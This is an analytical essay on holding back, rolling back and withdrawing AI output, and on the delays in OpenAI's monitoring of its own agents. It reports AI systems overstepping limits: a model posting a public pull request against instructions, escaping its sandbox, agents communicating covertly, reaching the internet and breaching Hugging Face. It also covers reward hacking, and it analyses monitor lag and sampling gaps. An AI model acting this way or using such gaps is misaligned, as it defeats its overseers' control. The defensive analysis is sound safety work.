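Compensation fails because nobody can unsend an email, and restoring a checkpoint fails because the retry can send the email again. In a parallel test, all the methods delivered the 500 valid emails. Two older database techniques also blocked every invalid email once the researchers connected them to the email tool, though they need more code per tool than Atomix does. The protection therefore comes from holding the email rather than from anything specific to Atomix.

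Holding effects back doesn't guarantee that either all of them happen or none do. If a transaction ends with two emails and the second permanently fails to send, the first has already gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues note that only the receiving services could prevent this, by supporting a joint commit.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses violations that emerge only from a combination of steps. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues on Slack. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon writes file changes to a shadow copy, places messages in an outbox and records which results each one came from. It checks the whole task before releasing anything.

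Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, and an unprotected agent committed the violation in every one. Versions of existing defences prevented 14 of the violations, noticed five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers wrote the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would stop other kinds of violation. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

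The average risky task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it, including the wait for approval, when the reviewer approved every request. Rejecting risky actions cut the average to 23.6 seconds because those tasks ended early. Rollback took about four milliseconds, and the agent could resume in all 15 trials. With Git, the version-control system many programmers would use, the restore command left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the agent couldn't resume in any of the 15 trials. Adding a command that deletes untracked files let the agent resume in 12 of 15, but Git still didn't restore changed file permissions.

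Other systems plan how to undo effects instead of holding them back. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans a workflow, and STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) instead describes a monitor that tries each proposed action on a disposable copy of a model of the world and checks the rules there. The result can be "holds", "violated" or "indeterminate", much like the three-valued verdicts of formal monitors. Because the check happens before the real action, there is nothing to undo, but the accuracy of the check is limited by the accuracy of the model.

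### Parallel and blocking checks in OpenAI's Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can run a check alongside the agent as Speck does, but without Speck's buffer. An input guardrail judges the user's request and by default starts at the same time as the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools when the guardrail trips. The SDK then raises an error and halts the run, but doesn't reverse finished tool calls. If the check takes four seconds and each step takes one, about four steps could finish before the run halts.

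If the developer sets `runInParallel` to false, the agent doesn't start until the guardrail has finished. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work". If the agent answers a question without tools, the speculative work is only wasted text, but an agent that can cancel orders may have cancelled one before the guardrail finishes.

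An output guardrail judges an agent's final answer and can keep it from the user, but it runs too late to stop the agent's tool calls. In a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the last.

Tool guardrails are closer to the output commit rule because they run before each call and can reject it. They cover only functions that the developer has defined as tools, not tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands and apply patches to files. For shell commands, edits and cancellations, OpenAI recommends human approval. The run pauses and returns a saved state, from which the application can resume once someone approves the action. If approval takes a day, the order the agent wanted to cancel may already have shipped.

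A developer could approximate Speck by leaving the input guardrail running in parallel with the agent and giving each consequential tool a guardrail that waits for the input verdict. This should be possible because tool guardrails are asynchronous functions, but the developer would have to write the code for it. The agent could then read files and draft text during the check, and only the consequential calls would wait.

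One of OpenAI's code samples is meant to detect requests for help with math homework, but its condition is reversed, so it trips on everything except math homework. The version in the guide on human review is correct. In the sample output guardrail, a missing answer from the judging model counts as "not triggered". OpenAI's separate Guardrails library also treats a check that fails to run as not triggered by default, and raises an error only in strict mode. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI's guide instead advises failing closed if a review times out.

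### Leaks, bystanders and wrong labels

An agent can leak information just by reading a web page. If it has seen a password, it can put the password in the address it requests, and the site's owner will find it in the server's log. Buffering the request doesn't help much, because the agent needs the page before it can continue. If four of the eight harmless steps in the worked example were web requests that had to wait for a verdict, the total wait would rise from eight seconds to 24.

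Waghmare and Sufi estimated the effect of guarding against such leaks by replaying recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have paused the attacker's action in 18 of 29 successful attacks. A rule that also paused web requests after the agent had read data, unless the destination was on an approved list, would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the added condition raised the number of pauses only from 1,895 to 1,904. The replay can't show whether a person would have refused the attacks when asked.

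Other people may also act on a change before the system undoes it. In Atomix, a hotel sees a booking as soon as the agent makes it. If the agent takes the last room for ten minutes and then cancels, another guest may already have gone elsewhere. No system can reverse that guest's decision, although Speck can roll back other programs on the same computer.

Undoing an agent's action can do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file to its state before the agent's edit, they erased a colleague's later changes in every test. Merging the versions kept the colleague's changes if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's edit, but a person had to resolve the conflict if both were on the same line. In Git, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Before restoring the old state, a system should therefore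 check whether anything has changed since the agent acted.

Rolling back the agent has its own risks. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always delete the latest part of an agent's context, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. If the system restores an agent to a point before a payment without recording that the payment went through, the agent may pay twice. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists five ways a correct rollback can still be insecure, including unrecorded external effects, outdated external information and incomplete internal state.

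All these systems also depend on someone classifying the actions correctly. In Atomix's test, one wrong label let 300 of 500 invalid emails go out. Such mistakes are likely, because even careful reviewers disagree. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with the help of an AI system and agreed with only 75, rating 67 tools as harder to reverse than the draft did and six as easier.

Sometimes no single reversibility label is right for an action. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and that none of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. *L3M* (2026) reduces the risk of overly optimistic labels by computing each tool's class from the least reversible kind of effect it can have. A tool can be declared harder to undo than its computed class, but if it is declared easier to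 undo, the system does not start.

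## Withdrawing output that others have already used: Flink SQL, the Claude API and DeepSeek's app

If a monitor flags output after its release, the application can try to withdraw the output and anything others have built on it. Stream processors do this well for tables of numbers. Chat applications can remove text from a conversation or a screen, but copies may already exist elsewhere. The stream-processing mechanisms below come from the sources, but applying them to model output is an inference.

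### Three ways to refine a result

Akidau and colleagues give the Dataflow model three ways to issue a second result for the same window. In discarding mode, each result covers only the data that arrived since the last one. In accumulating mode, each result covers all the data so far and is meant to replace the previous one. In accumulating and retracting mode, the system withdraws the old result before it issues the new one.

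The QCon talk *Fundamentals of Stream Processing with Apache Beam* (2016) compares the modes on a window that receives a 3, then a 5 and a 1, and finally a late 2. The correct sum is 11.

| Mode | Results issued | Consumer that keeps only the latest | Consumer that adds them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding | 3, 6, 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Accumulating | 3, 9, 11 | 11 | 23 |
| Accumulating and retracting | 3, then −3 and 9, then −9 and 11 | 11 | 11 |

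Only the last mode gives both consumers the right answer. It is also the hardest to build, and Beam didn't yet have it at the time of the talk.

Overwriting fails when the corrected result belongs in a different place from the old one. Akidau and colleagues describe a video service that groups viewing records into sessions and looks for unpopular ads, which people watch for less than five seconds in most sessions. Suppose a session first seems to contain four seconds of an ad, and a phone that was offline later reports another thirty. The session now belongs in the count of long views, but adding it there doesn't remove it from the count of short views. The earlier entry has to be retracted.

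A monitor like SentGuard, which judges the whole prefix again after each sentence, works in accumulating mode. This is enough for a screen that shows only the latest verdict, but a program that has already acted on an earlier "safe" verdict needs an explicit retraction.

### One withdrawn row in Flink SQL

Flink SQL lets developers write stream-processing programs as database queries. Apache Flink represents each table as a stream of four kinds of change message: +I inserts a row, −D deletes a row, −U withdraws the old version of an updated row, and +U supplies the new version.

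Suppose an AI agent reads customers' emails and records each complaint as a numbered row with the product's name. One query counts the complaints about each product, and a second ranks the products by that count, breaking ties alphabetically. The lamp has three complaints, the kettle two and the radio one. A monitor then finds that the agent invented complaint 17, about the lamp, and the application deletes the row.

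| Table | Before | Change messages | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Six rows | −D (17, lamp) | Five rows |
| Counts | Lamp 3, kettle 2, radio 1 | −U (lamp, 3), +U (lamp, 2) | Lamp 2, kettle 2, radio 1 |
| Ranking | Lamp, kettle, radio | −U (1, lamp), +U (1, kettle), −U (2, kettle), +U (2, lamp) | Kettle, lamp, radio |

One deletion has produced six further messages, and the kettle is now in first place although nobody has filed a new complaint about it. Borealis's undo record would have withdrawn everything after a given point, but Flink withdraws single rows, so genuine complaints filed after number 17 stay. But if a manager has already ordered a new lamp design, none of these messages cancels the order.

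A withdrawal can take a lot of computation when the output is a ranking. Apache Flink's *Dynamic Tables* warns that a change to one row may force the system to update every row ranked below it. If the top product in a ranking of 10,000 fell to last place, all 10,000 positions would change.

Flink can also work in upsert mode, which leaves out the −U messages. The counting query then sends only "lamp, 2", and the consumer overwrites whatever it has stored under "lamp". This halves the number of messages per update, but every row needs a unique key.

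### Identifiers, stored state and subtraction

A retraction works only if the consumer can identify the withdrawn row, still has the information it needs to correct its own result, and can subtract the row's contribution from that result.

Flink can easily identify the row to withdraw when rows have stable keys. Without a key, it has to match the complete row, and a single changed value prevents the match. Apache Flink's *Determinism in Continuous Queries* describes a real case in which a query combined orders with delivery records and added the current time to each row. A retraction computed later would contain a later time and match nothing, and the query failed with an error.

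Model output is at least as unstable, because a model may word a sentence differently when it repeats it. A retraction should therefore identify the withdrawn text by the answer's identifier and a range of positions, not by its wording.

The consumer may also need to have kept the original. Some of Flink's deletions contain only the key. A counting query that received "delete complaint 17" without the word "lamp" could subtract one from the right product only if it had stored complaint 17. Likewise, an agent that kept a summary and discarded the text can't use an instruction to withdraw tokens 700 to 720.

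Storing everything forever takes too much space, so developers set an expiry time. In *Delete message incorrectly ignored in SinkUpsertMaterializer*, Lee describes how this can fail when the expiry time is ten hours. A row arrives at 00:00:01 and its deletion arrives at 10:00:02, one second too late. Flink ignores the deletion, so the row stays in the final table forever.

If Flink acted on every late deletion, it would delete any newer version that had replaced the row in the meantime. Lee considers leftover data less harmful than lost data. The opposite may be true for dangerous text, since an application can usually restore a harmless answer it deleted by mistake.

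Other parts of Flink handle late withdrawals differently. An Apache Flink bug report describes a step that ranks rows and stops with an error when it receives a retraction for a row it no longer stores. This is inconvenient, but it alerts the operator to the problem. If the developer asked for messages in order, a proposed Flink function for reading change messages would discard any that arrived behind the watermark, including late deletions. The same function would stop with an error if it met an unfamiliar type of message, unless the developer had told it to skip such messages silently.

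According to a proposal on Apache's developer wiki, one Flink component keeps the entire history of changes so that it can roll back, which leads to "massive state sizes". The proposal would let users choose strategies that use fewer resources but can't roll back.

Finally, the consumer has to be able to remove a withdrawn value's effect from its results. This is easy for a count or a sum but harder for a maximum. If the 9 is withdrawn from 3, 7 and 9, the system can find the new maximum only if it has kept the 7. Alibaba Cloud, which sells a hosted version of Flink, lists two Flink operations that accept only insertions, so a developer who wants withdrawals to reach the end of a program has to avoid them.

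### The Claude API: discarding a stopped answer

Anthropic's classifiers can stop a Claude model in the middle of a streamed answer. The client receives the stop reason "refusal", usually with a policy area such as cyber or biological harm. The client still has the text that already arrived, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard it. The documented notice doesn't include a position in the text, so the client can't remove only the bad sentence. The customer still pays for the tokens already streamed.

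A client can easily miss the notice. The response has the HTTP status code for success, so a program that watches only for errors won't detect it. If the request was part of a batch, its result type is "succeeded". In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", so the client also has to check a second field, `stop_details`.

Clearing the screen isn't enough, because a client normally resends the whole conversation with each request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* requires the client to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the history. Otherwise the refusals continue, presumably because the classifier reads the same material each time. Deleting only the partial answer may not help, since the user's request may have triggered the refusal.

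Anthropic's sample code clears the entire history, so a refusal on turn 30 also deletes 29 turns that caused no trouble. Removing only the last turn would keep them, but the client must then track where that turn begins, including any documents or tool results that belong to it. Neither method deletes text that the client saved to a file or that a second agent received, so the developer has to write code for those cases.

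Anthropic also offers a fallback, in which another Claude model takes over when a classifier stops the first. On a streaming request, the client has already received the partial text, so that text stays valid and the second model continues from it. If the first model had begun a harmful passage, the user keeps that beginning. On a non-streaming request, the API has not yet sent the partial text, so it leaves that text out and the second model starts again.

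A block in the response marks the point where one model took over from the other. When the client returns the conversation on the next turn, it must leave this block in place and keep the text on both sides, but drop the first model's reasoning and any calls that model made to the client's own tools. The API rejects the request if it includes reasoning from both sides and the block is missing or has moved.

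Dropping a tool call is harmless unless the client has already run it, in which case the second model might repeat the action, as an agent can after a rollback. The client should therefore wait for the answer to finish before running a tool, and log any call it has already run.

If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, Anthropic's API returns the refusal instead. A client that relies on fallback therefore still needs code to discard a partial answer, and that code may run for the first time under heavy load.

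### DeepSeek's app: text that vanishes after the reader has seen it

DeepSeek's chatbot app displays text and then removes it while the user watches. The documented cases involve political censorship rather than safety, but an app that removed dangerous instructions this way would also leave users with whatever they had already read.

Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, tested DeepSeek's app for the German broadcaster DW. When asked in English about camps in Xinjiang, the app wrote 677 words, deleted them two seconds later and replaced them with "Let's talk about something else". An 800-word answer about Tibet disappeared just as quickly. Li still published word counts and quotations from the deleted answers, and advised readers to save their answers fast.

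An ordinary reader who reads 160 tokens in half a minute would have read about 50 words, or 8% of the answer, before it was deleted. This assumes the answer was written at 80 tokens a second, a speed DW didn't measure. At that speed, the 677 English words took about 11 seconds to write, and the deletion came two seconds later. A screenshot or a program that copied the stream could have saved far more.

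Futurism also describes a screen recording in which an error message replaces an answer. For AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026), testers asked nine models about feminism in China, and twice text appeared and then disappeared. In one exchange, on November 17, 2026, they saved DeepSeek's visible reasoning a few seconds after submitting the question. It showed that the model had found 29 search results and opened five pages, including reports about closed accounts. The exposed text can therefore include the model's notes and sources as well as its answer.

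Deleting output can also reveal what triggered the filter. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes asking DeepSeek's app for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. The app named several scientists, then deleted the whole list as soon as it began to write "Liu", the family name of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned writer who won the peace prize in 2010. The timing showed which name had set off the filter. Someone trying to evade a safety filter could learn its triggers in the same way.

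Lantern, a collection of research findings, reports that five Chinese chatbot services sent part or all of an answer to the user's device even when they blocked it. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen were on average nearly as long as successful ones. Baidu's service displayed only a word or two but sent the complete answer, so any program that records the traffic gets the full text.

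*The Streaming Rollback Problem*, a blog post on tianpan.co, suggests removing only the offending passage and showing the reader that it was removed. This would make DeepSeek's kind of withdrawal more useful for safety. If an app deletes a wrong dose of medicine and merely changes the subject, a reader who remembers the dose may still take it, but a notice that the dose was wrong would give them a reason not to.

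### Voice agents: words already heard

A voice agent can't delete a word the caller has heard, but it has an advantage over a chat window because speech is slow. At 150 words a minute, the caller hears about 3.3 tokens a second, while the model may write 80. A 160-token answer takes two seconds to write and 48 to say, so most of it is still in a buffer when the verdict arrives.

Assume that the agent starts speaking at once and that each verdict comes two seconds after its token. Token *n* is written at *n* ÷ 80 seconds and heard at about 0.3*n* seconds, so the caller hears it before its verdict if

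0.3*n* < *n* ÷ 80 + 2

which is true only for the first six tokens, or four or five words. If the agent waited two seconds before speaking, the caller would hear nothing unjudged. Even a monitor that needed the complete answer would deliver its verdict after four seconds, when the caller had heard ten words. These figures assume that the agent writes text and then converts it to speech, and that the monitor keeps up.

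When a flag arrives, the agent can delete the audio it hasn't played and correct aloud what it has: "I gave you the wrong dose. Please don't take it." This requires a record of exactly where playback stopped, because correcting something the caller never heard would confuse them and might reveal what the monitor had caught.

The agent's conversation history should also match what the caller heard. Anthropic's sample code removes the whole answer from the history after a refusal. If the agent does the same and the caller then asks about "the second thing you mentioned", the agent has no record of it. It could instead keep a short note that it said something wrong and withdrew it, without repeating the wrong words. Recordings and transcripts of the call are separate copies and must be corrected too.

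### A pull request that OpenAI closed too late

Withdrawal can fail even when the sender reacts quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and named it PowerCool. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions ask for a pull request (a public proposal to change a project's code), and the model opened one on GitHub.

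OpenAI quickly closed pull request 287, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record submissions cite it, and the number of training steps needed fell from 3,030 in the first to 2,890 in the last. One of the six came from a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, during a test by the company Prime Intellect. Opus had read the pull request and used its discoveries.

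Closing a pull request ends the proposal but normally leaves its text and code readable. Deleting the page would have hidden the original but left the six submissions unchanged. Removing PowerCool from them would require retraining each model without it, and some results might no longer be records. The contest's ranking would change, as the product ranking did after the deletion of complaint 17, but no system exists to send the messages.

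The leaked method was useful and apparently harmless, so the other participants had little reason to remove it. They also had a reason to cite it, which is why OpenAI could list the submissions that built on it. People who copied a leaked password or a dangerous procedure would be less likely to say where they got it.

### Reaching copies, summaries, memories and training data

Suppose a company withdraws a research agent's answer a day after releasing it. By then an employee has pasted the answer into an email, and a second agent has summarised it together with nine other documents. The second agent has stored a conclusion from the summary in its long-term memory, and a developer has added the summary to a training set. A retraction has to reach the email, the summary, the stored conclusion and the training set, and each needs a different response.

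| What others made from the answer | Response to the retraction |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | Delete it, and warn anyone who has read it |
| Summary of ten documents | Write it again from the other nine |
| Entry in an agent's memory | Delete it, and review decisions that relied on it |
| Training example not yet used | Delete it |
| Model trained on the example | Train again from a version saved before the example, or accept the influence |

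Finding these items requires a record of what each was made from. If every item lists the identifiers of its direct sources, a program can start at the withdrawn answer, find everything made from it, then everything made from those items, and so on. The memory entry needs to list only the summary, because the summary lists the answer. Cordon, the system that checks an agent's whole task before releasing anything, keeps a similar record within a single task. The record needed here would have to span different programs and companies.

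One missing link hides everything beyond it. If each link has a 90% chance of being on record, and the links are independent, the program will find

0.9² = 81%

of the items two steps away and 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of those five steps away.

A record can also include too much. The cautious rule, as with Speck's held-back effects, is to list a model's whole context as a source. If an agent read the withdrawn answer on Monday and kept it in context all week, that answer would be listed as a source for everything the agent wrote until Friday. Recording only the documents the agent cites would shorten the list but miss influence the agent didn't mention. The company could use the short list to decide what to delete and the long one to decide what to review.

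The record is useless if consumers have stopped listening by the time the retraction comes. Let *L* be the longest time after release at which the company may still withdraw an answer, like the allowed lateness of a stream processor. Let *D* be the longest time that any consumer takes to pass a retraction on. A consumer *k* steps away must then keep listening, and keep its records, until

*L* + *k* × *D*

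after the original release. If the company allows itself 24 hours and each step may take one hour, a consumer three steps away has to listen for 27 hours. In Lee's example, Flink's memory was one second too short. Within a single streamed answer the period can be much shorter, as with Azure's asynchronous filter, whose signal should come within about 1,000 characters.

Consumers who copied from a public web page usually haven't subscribed to any messages. The speedrun participants would have had to check for themselves whether pull request 287 was still open before using it. A program can check this automatically just before it sends or publishes anything, if the source keeps a public list of withdrawn identifiers.

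The list doesn't need to include the withdrawn text, and repeating it would spread it further. Anthropic's fallback system recognises a conversation for about an hour by storing a hash, a short code computed from the content, instead of the content itself. A list of hashes could identify exact copies of withdrawn text in the same way. It would miss a paraphrase or a copy with one comma changed, so summaries still need a record of their sources.

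Anyone who plans to use output in a way that can't be reversed should wait until the listening period ends. A developer who collects training data could hold each new document for 27 hours and then check the list once more. The delay hardly matters for a training run that lasts weeks, and it could save the developer from repeating one.

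## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents: verdicts that follow the action

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and other AI models review what those agents do. The agents' output is largely actions, such as running a command or changing a file, which OpenAI can't withdraw by clearing a screen. The company described this monitoring in March, July and October 2026. The facts below come from OpenAI, people who studied its reports, and the press. The comparisons with watermarks are inferences.

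### March: a clock that starts when the session ends

In March, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.4 Thinking was reviewing its internal coding agents' sessions. The model received everything an agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI said less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its coverage. According to Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, the model reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of completion.

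The word "completion" matters more than the number. If a session lasts *T* hours and the review arrives *r* hours after it ends, an action taken *s* hours into the session waits

(*T* − *s*) + *r*

for its verdict. In a six-hour session with a half-hour review, the first action waits six and a half hours, an action at the halfway point waits three and a half, and only the last waits 30 minutes. An agent that acts once a minute has taken 360 actions before the verdict on any of them. If the clock started at each action instead, no action would wait longer than half an hour, and at most about 30 would be unjudged at any moment.

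Ellis's article describes the monitoring as real-time, which is roughly true of a two-minute session. In a long session, none of the actions has a verdict until the session ends, when all of them are covered at once. The same thing happens when OpenAI's interface scores a streamed answer. OpenAI has since built agents that can work for days or weeks, and under the March arrangement the first action of a week-long session would wait a week for a verdict.

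By then the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions, IT Brief Australia reported. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, that is one alert per 20,000 sessions, or about seven a day, few enough for people to read carefully. It also means about 93 sessions a minute. If every review took the full half hour, nearly 2,800 finished sessions would be waiting for a verdict at any time.

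The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and found others. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what the monitor missed, because employees are most likely to report behavior that is easy to see. IT Brief Australia noted that a shorter delay would make the system more useful for security and might eventually allow it to check actions before they happen.

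### July: judging a session while it runs

The case for a shorter delay became stronger when OpenAI tested a model built for very long tasks, the same one behind the pull request that OpenAI closed too late. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, before it found one. A review that began after the session ended would have been too late to stop it. A monitor that read the session as it happened might have detected the search and stopped the agent before it published anything.

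OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built such a monitor. It reviews the agent's trajectory (the whole sequence of actions so far) for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the agent may continue. Like Cordon, the monitor is meant to catch harmful combinations of steps that look acceptable individually.

Rereading the whole trajectory at every check is expensive. Suppose each of the 360 actions adds 500 tokens to the record, which makes 180,000 tokens in all. A monitor that rereads everything after every action processes

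500 × (1 + 2 + … + 360) ≈ 32.5 million tokens

or about 180 times the length of the session. Checking after every tenth action brings this down to 3.3 million but lets an action wait up to ten minutes for its check to begin. A monitor can save much of this work by storing its intermediate computations. OpenAI's July account gives no figure for how often the monitor checks or how long a check takes, so the lag of this version is unknown.

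Pausing is a milder response than stopping, because after a false alarm the user can let the agent continue. But a session paused overnight may sit idle until someone wakes up. The person who decides whether the agent has overstepped is also waiting for its results, and so may be inclined to approve what it did. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. A pause also doesn't undo finished actions, so it protects against irreversible ones only if the system holds back their effects, as Speck does.

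OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The test has obvious limits:

- OpenAI published no counts.
- The model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehavior in the replay, partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly, so before and after aren't strictly comparable.
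- OpenAI had developed its safeguards in response to incidents like these, and new kinds of misbehavior may be harder to catch.

The severity ratings are also open to some doubt, because a rating based on the outcome understates the harm a late verdict might have allowed. In one of the missed cases, the agent issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine. The command timed out and never ran, so the harm was low, but the same command on a machine that responded faster could have destroyed hours of work.

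### October: four layers and a random sample

By October 29, 2026, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, its monitoring system had four automated layers, numbered from zero, followed by people. The layers' names show broadly how the work is divided. The 5% sample in the first row comes from a news summary of the page, and the later handovers are inferred from the layers' names and order.

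| Layer | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Measure the agent's internal activity as it works | Whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Reads the selected traffic | Cases that look suspicious |
| 2: investigative agent | Looks further into a suspicious case | Cases that still look serious |
| 3: automated investigation | Assembles a fuller account of the case | Findings that people can act on |
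| Human response | Decides whether to stop the agent, contain the damage or dismiss the alarm | |

Activation probes, like Kelp, read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes one way to build them. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting models, wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers used simple made-up coding examples, and took the difference between two averages:

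*d* = average activity when cheating − average activity when not cheating

The result is a direction *d* in the space of the model's internal activity. For each new token with activity *h*, a probe can compute the product *h* · *d*, which is large when the activity points the same way as in the cheating examples. This takes almost no time. OpenAI may build its probes differently, but they also take little computation. Goodfire says that using a second language model to judge every output is slow and prohibitively expensive at scale. As an example of that scale, it cites an investigation in which Anthropic had 481 million transcripts to consider.

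A probe used as a first layer has to be selective as well as fast. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs in tests of three open models on three benchmarks. If OpenAI's agents cheated that often and the probes flagged every instance, the reviewer would receive at least half of all traffic. The probes therefore have to separate serious cases from common ones, or use a high threshold and miss more cases.

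A probe can also respond to the right concept for the wrong reason. James Henry, who builds probes, points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that they detect whether a concept is present, not what the model intends. An agent that writes a test to catch cheaters might well activate the direction for cheating. Henry also cites a 2021 finding that a neuron in an older language model seemed to encode one simple concept, but did not do so on a different dataset. A probe that works on coding sessions may need retesting before anyone relies on it for cybersecurity work. But Goodfire's probes caught some cheating that models reading the agent's written reasoning had missed, which is a good argument for using both.

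Suppose there are 100,000 sessions a day and the probes flag 1% of them. The reviewer then receives those 1,000 sessions and a random 5% of the other 99,000, or 4,950, for a total of 5,950. More than four-fifths of the sessions it reviews come from the random sample. The remaining 94,050 sessions get a verdict only from the probes.

Such a system needs two watermarks, one for the probes and one for the reviewer, as with the monitor that takes over under load. But here the reviewer will never give a verdict on 94% of the sessions. A program that waited for that verdict before releasing an agent's work would usually wait forever, unless the system signaled that the reviewer had not received the session.

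### What a 5% sample can reveal

The random sample exists to find what the probes miss. If a probe misses a single bad session, the chance that the sample includes it is 5%. If it misses *n*, and the system draws each session independently, the chance that the reviewer receives at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Sessions the probes missed | Chance that the reviewer receives at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
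| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 90 | 99% |

A reviewer may receive a bad session and fail to recognise the problem in it. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the bad sessions it receives, the effective rate falls from 5% to 4%, and it takes 17 missed sessions instead of 14 to reach an even chance of discovering one.

If the system samples whole sessions, fourteen bad actions in one session count as one draw, so the chance that the reviewer sees any of them stays at 5%. Fourteen bad sessions count as fourteen draws, however closely the agents coordinate, because the operator selects sessions at random. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a large group of agents than a lone one. Goodfire describes the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as the work of hundreds of agents. If the attack had involved 300 sessions and the probes had missed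 them all, a 5% sample would have contained about 15 of them, and the chance that it contained none would have been less than one in a million.

Finding a recurring fault this way may take a long time. If the probes miss one bad session a day, the first missed session reaches the reviewer after 20 days on average. Even if each verdict in the sample arrives within minutes, the reviewer would still find the fault weeks late.

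The sample is more useful for measuring how often the probes fail. Three bad sessions in a 5% sample suggest about 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 in all the unflagged traffic, though with so few cases the true number could easily be half or double that. If the probes missed 59 sessions, the chance that none of them would be in the sample is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so a sample with no bad sessions is still consistent with several dozen misses. This holds whether the traffic was 10,000 sessions or ten million. More traffic tightens the bound on the failure rate but not on the number of failures, which is what matters for break-ins.

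### Tests on recorded incidents

OpenAI tested the October system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audited current internal traffic, and had red-teamers try to defeat it. According to the news summary, the system flagged 79.6% of the recorded incidents as urgent, and results on this test varied widely with the model doing the monitoring.

The other 20.4% weren't necessarily missed. Some may have received a less urgent flag, and someone might have looked at them the next day, but an agent breaking into a server will have finished by then. The 79.6% figure is also probably somewhat high, because the recordings include only incidents that somebody noticed.

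The large differences between monitor models are another reason for each verdict to name the model that gave it.

OpenAI also replayed the July intrusion into Hugging Face. According to the same summary, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This agrees with OpenAI's August report, which Henry quotes as saying that the monitoring then in use would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

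The alert would have come late for the event inside OpenAI's own network. At 80 tokens a second, an agent can write 144,000 tokens in half an hour, so it could have done a great deal there before anyone received a page. The same alert would have come more than a day before the event involving Hugging Face, leaving enough time to wake someone, investigate and shut down the evaluation.

That margin depends on judging sessions while they run. The replay implies that at least 30 hours passed between the escape and the breach. Under the March arrangement, OpenAI would have had a verdict in time only on sessions that ended within that period. If an agent had worked without a break from the escape to the breach, the verdict would have arrived after the breach.

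A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert. OpenAI's staff had earlier received a warning about the same agents and let them continue.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a record of detection delays

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, compiled a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave in August (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Sam Sabin of Axios reported the early warnings from OpenAI's technical report (*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026). The following table combines the two.

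| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team had observed both |
| June 27 | A cybersecurity tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to agents using the message board, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4 | The agents' activity caused an outage | OpenAI revoked credentials and deleted the messages |
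| July 8 | Agents found a new way to communicate | No detection reported |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, unaware of its own part |
| July 19 | Agents had been attacking OpenAI's own systems since July 8 | OpenAI identified the attack and began revoking credentials |
| July 20 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that its investigation had found | Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible |

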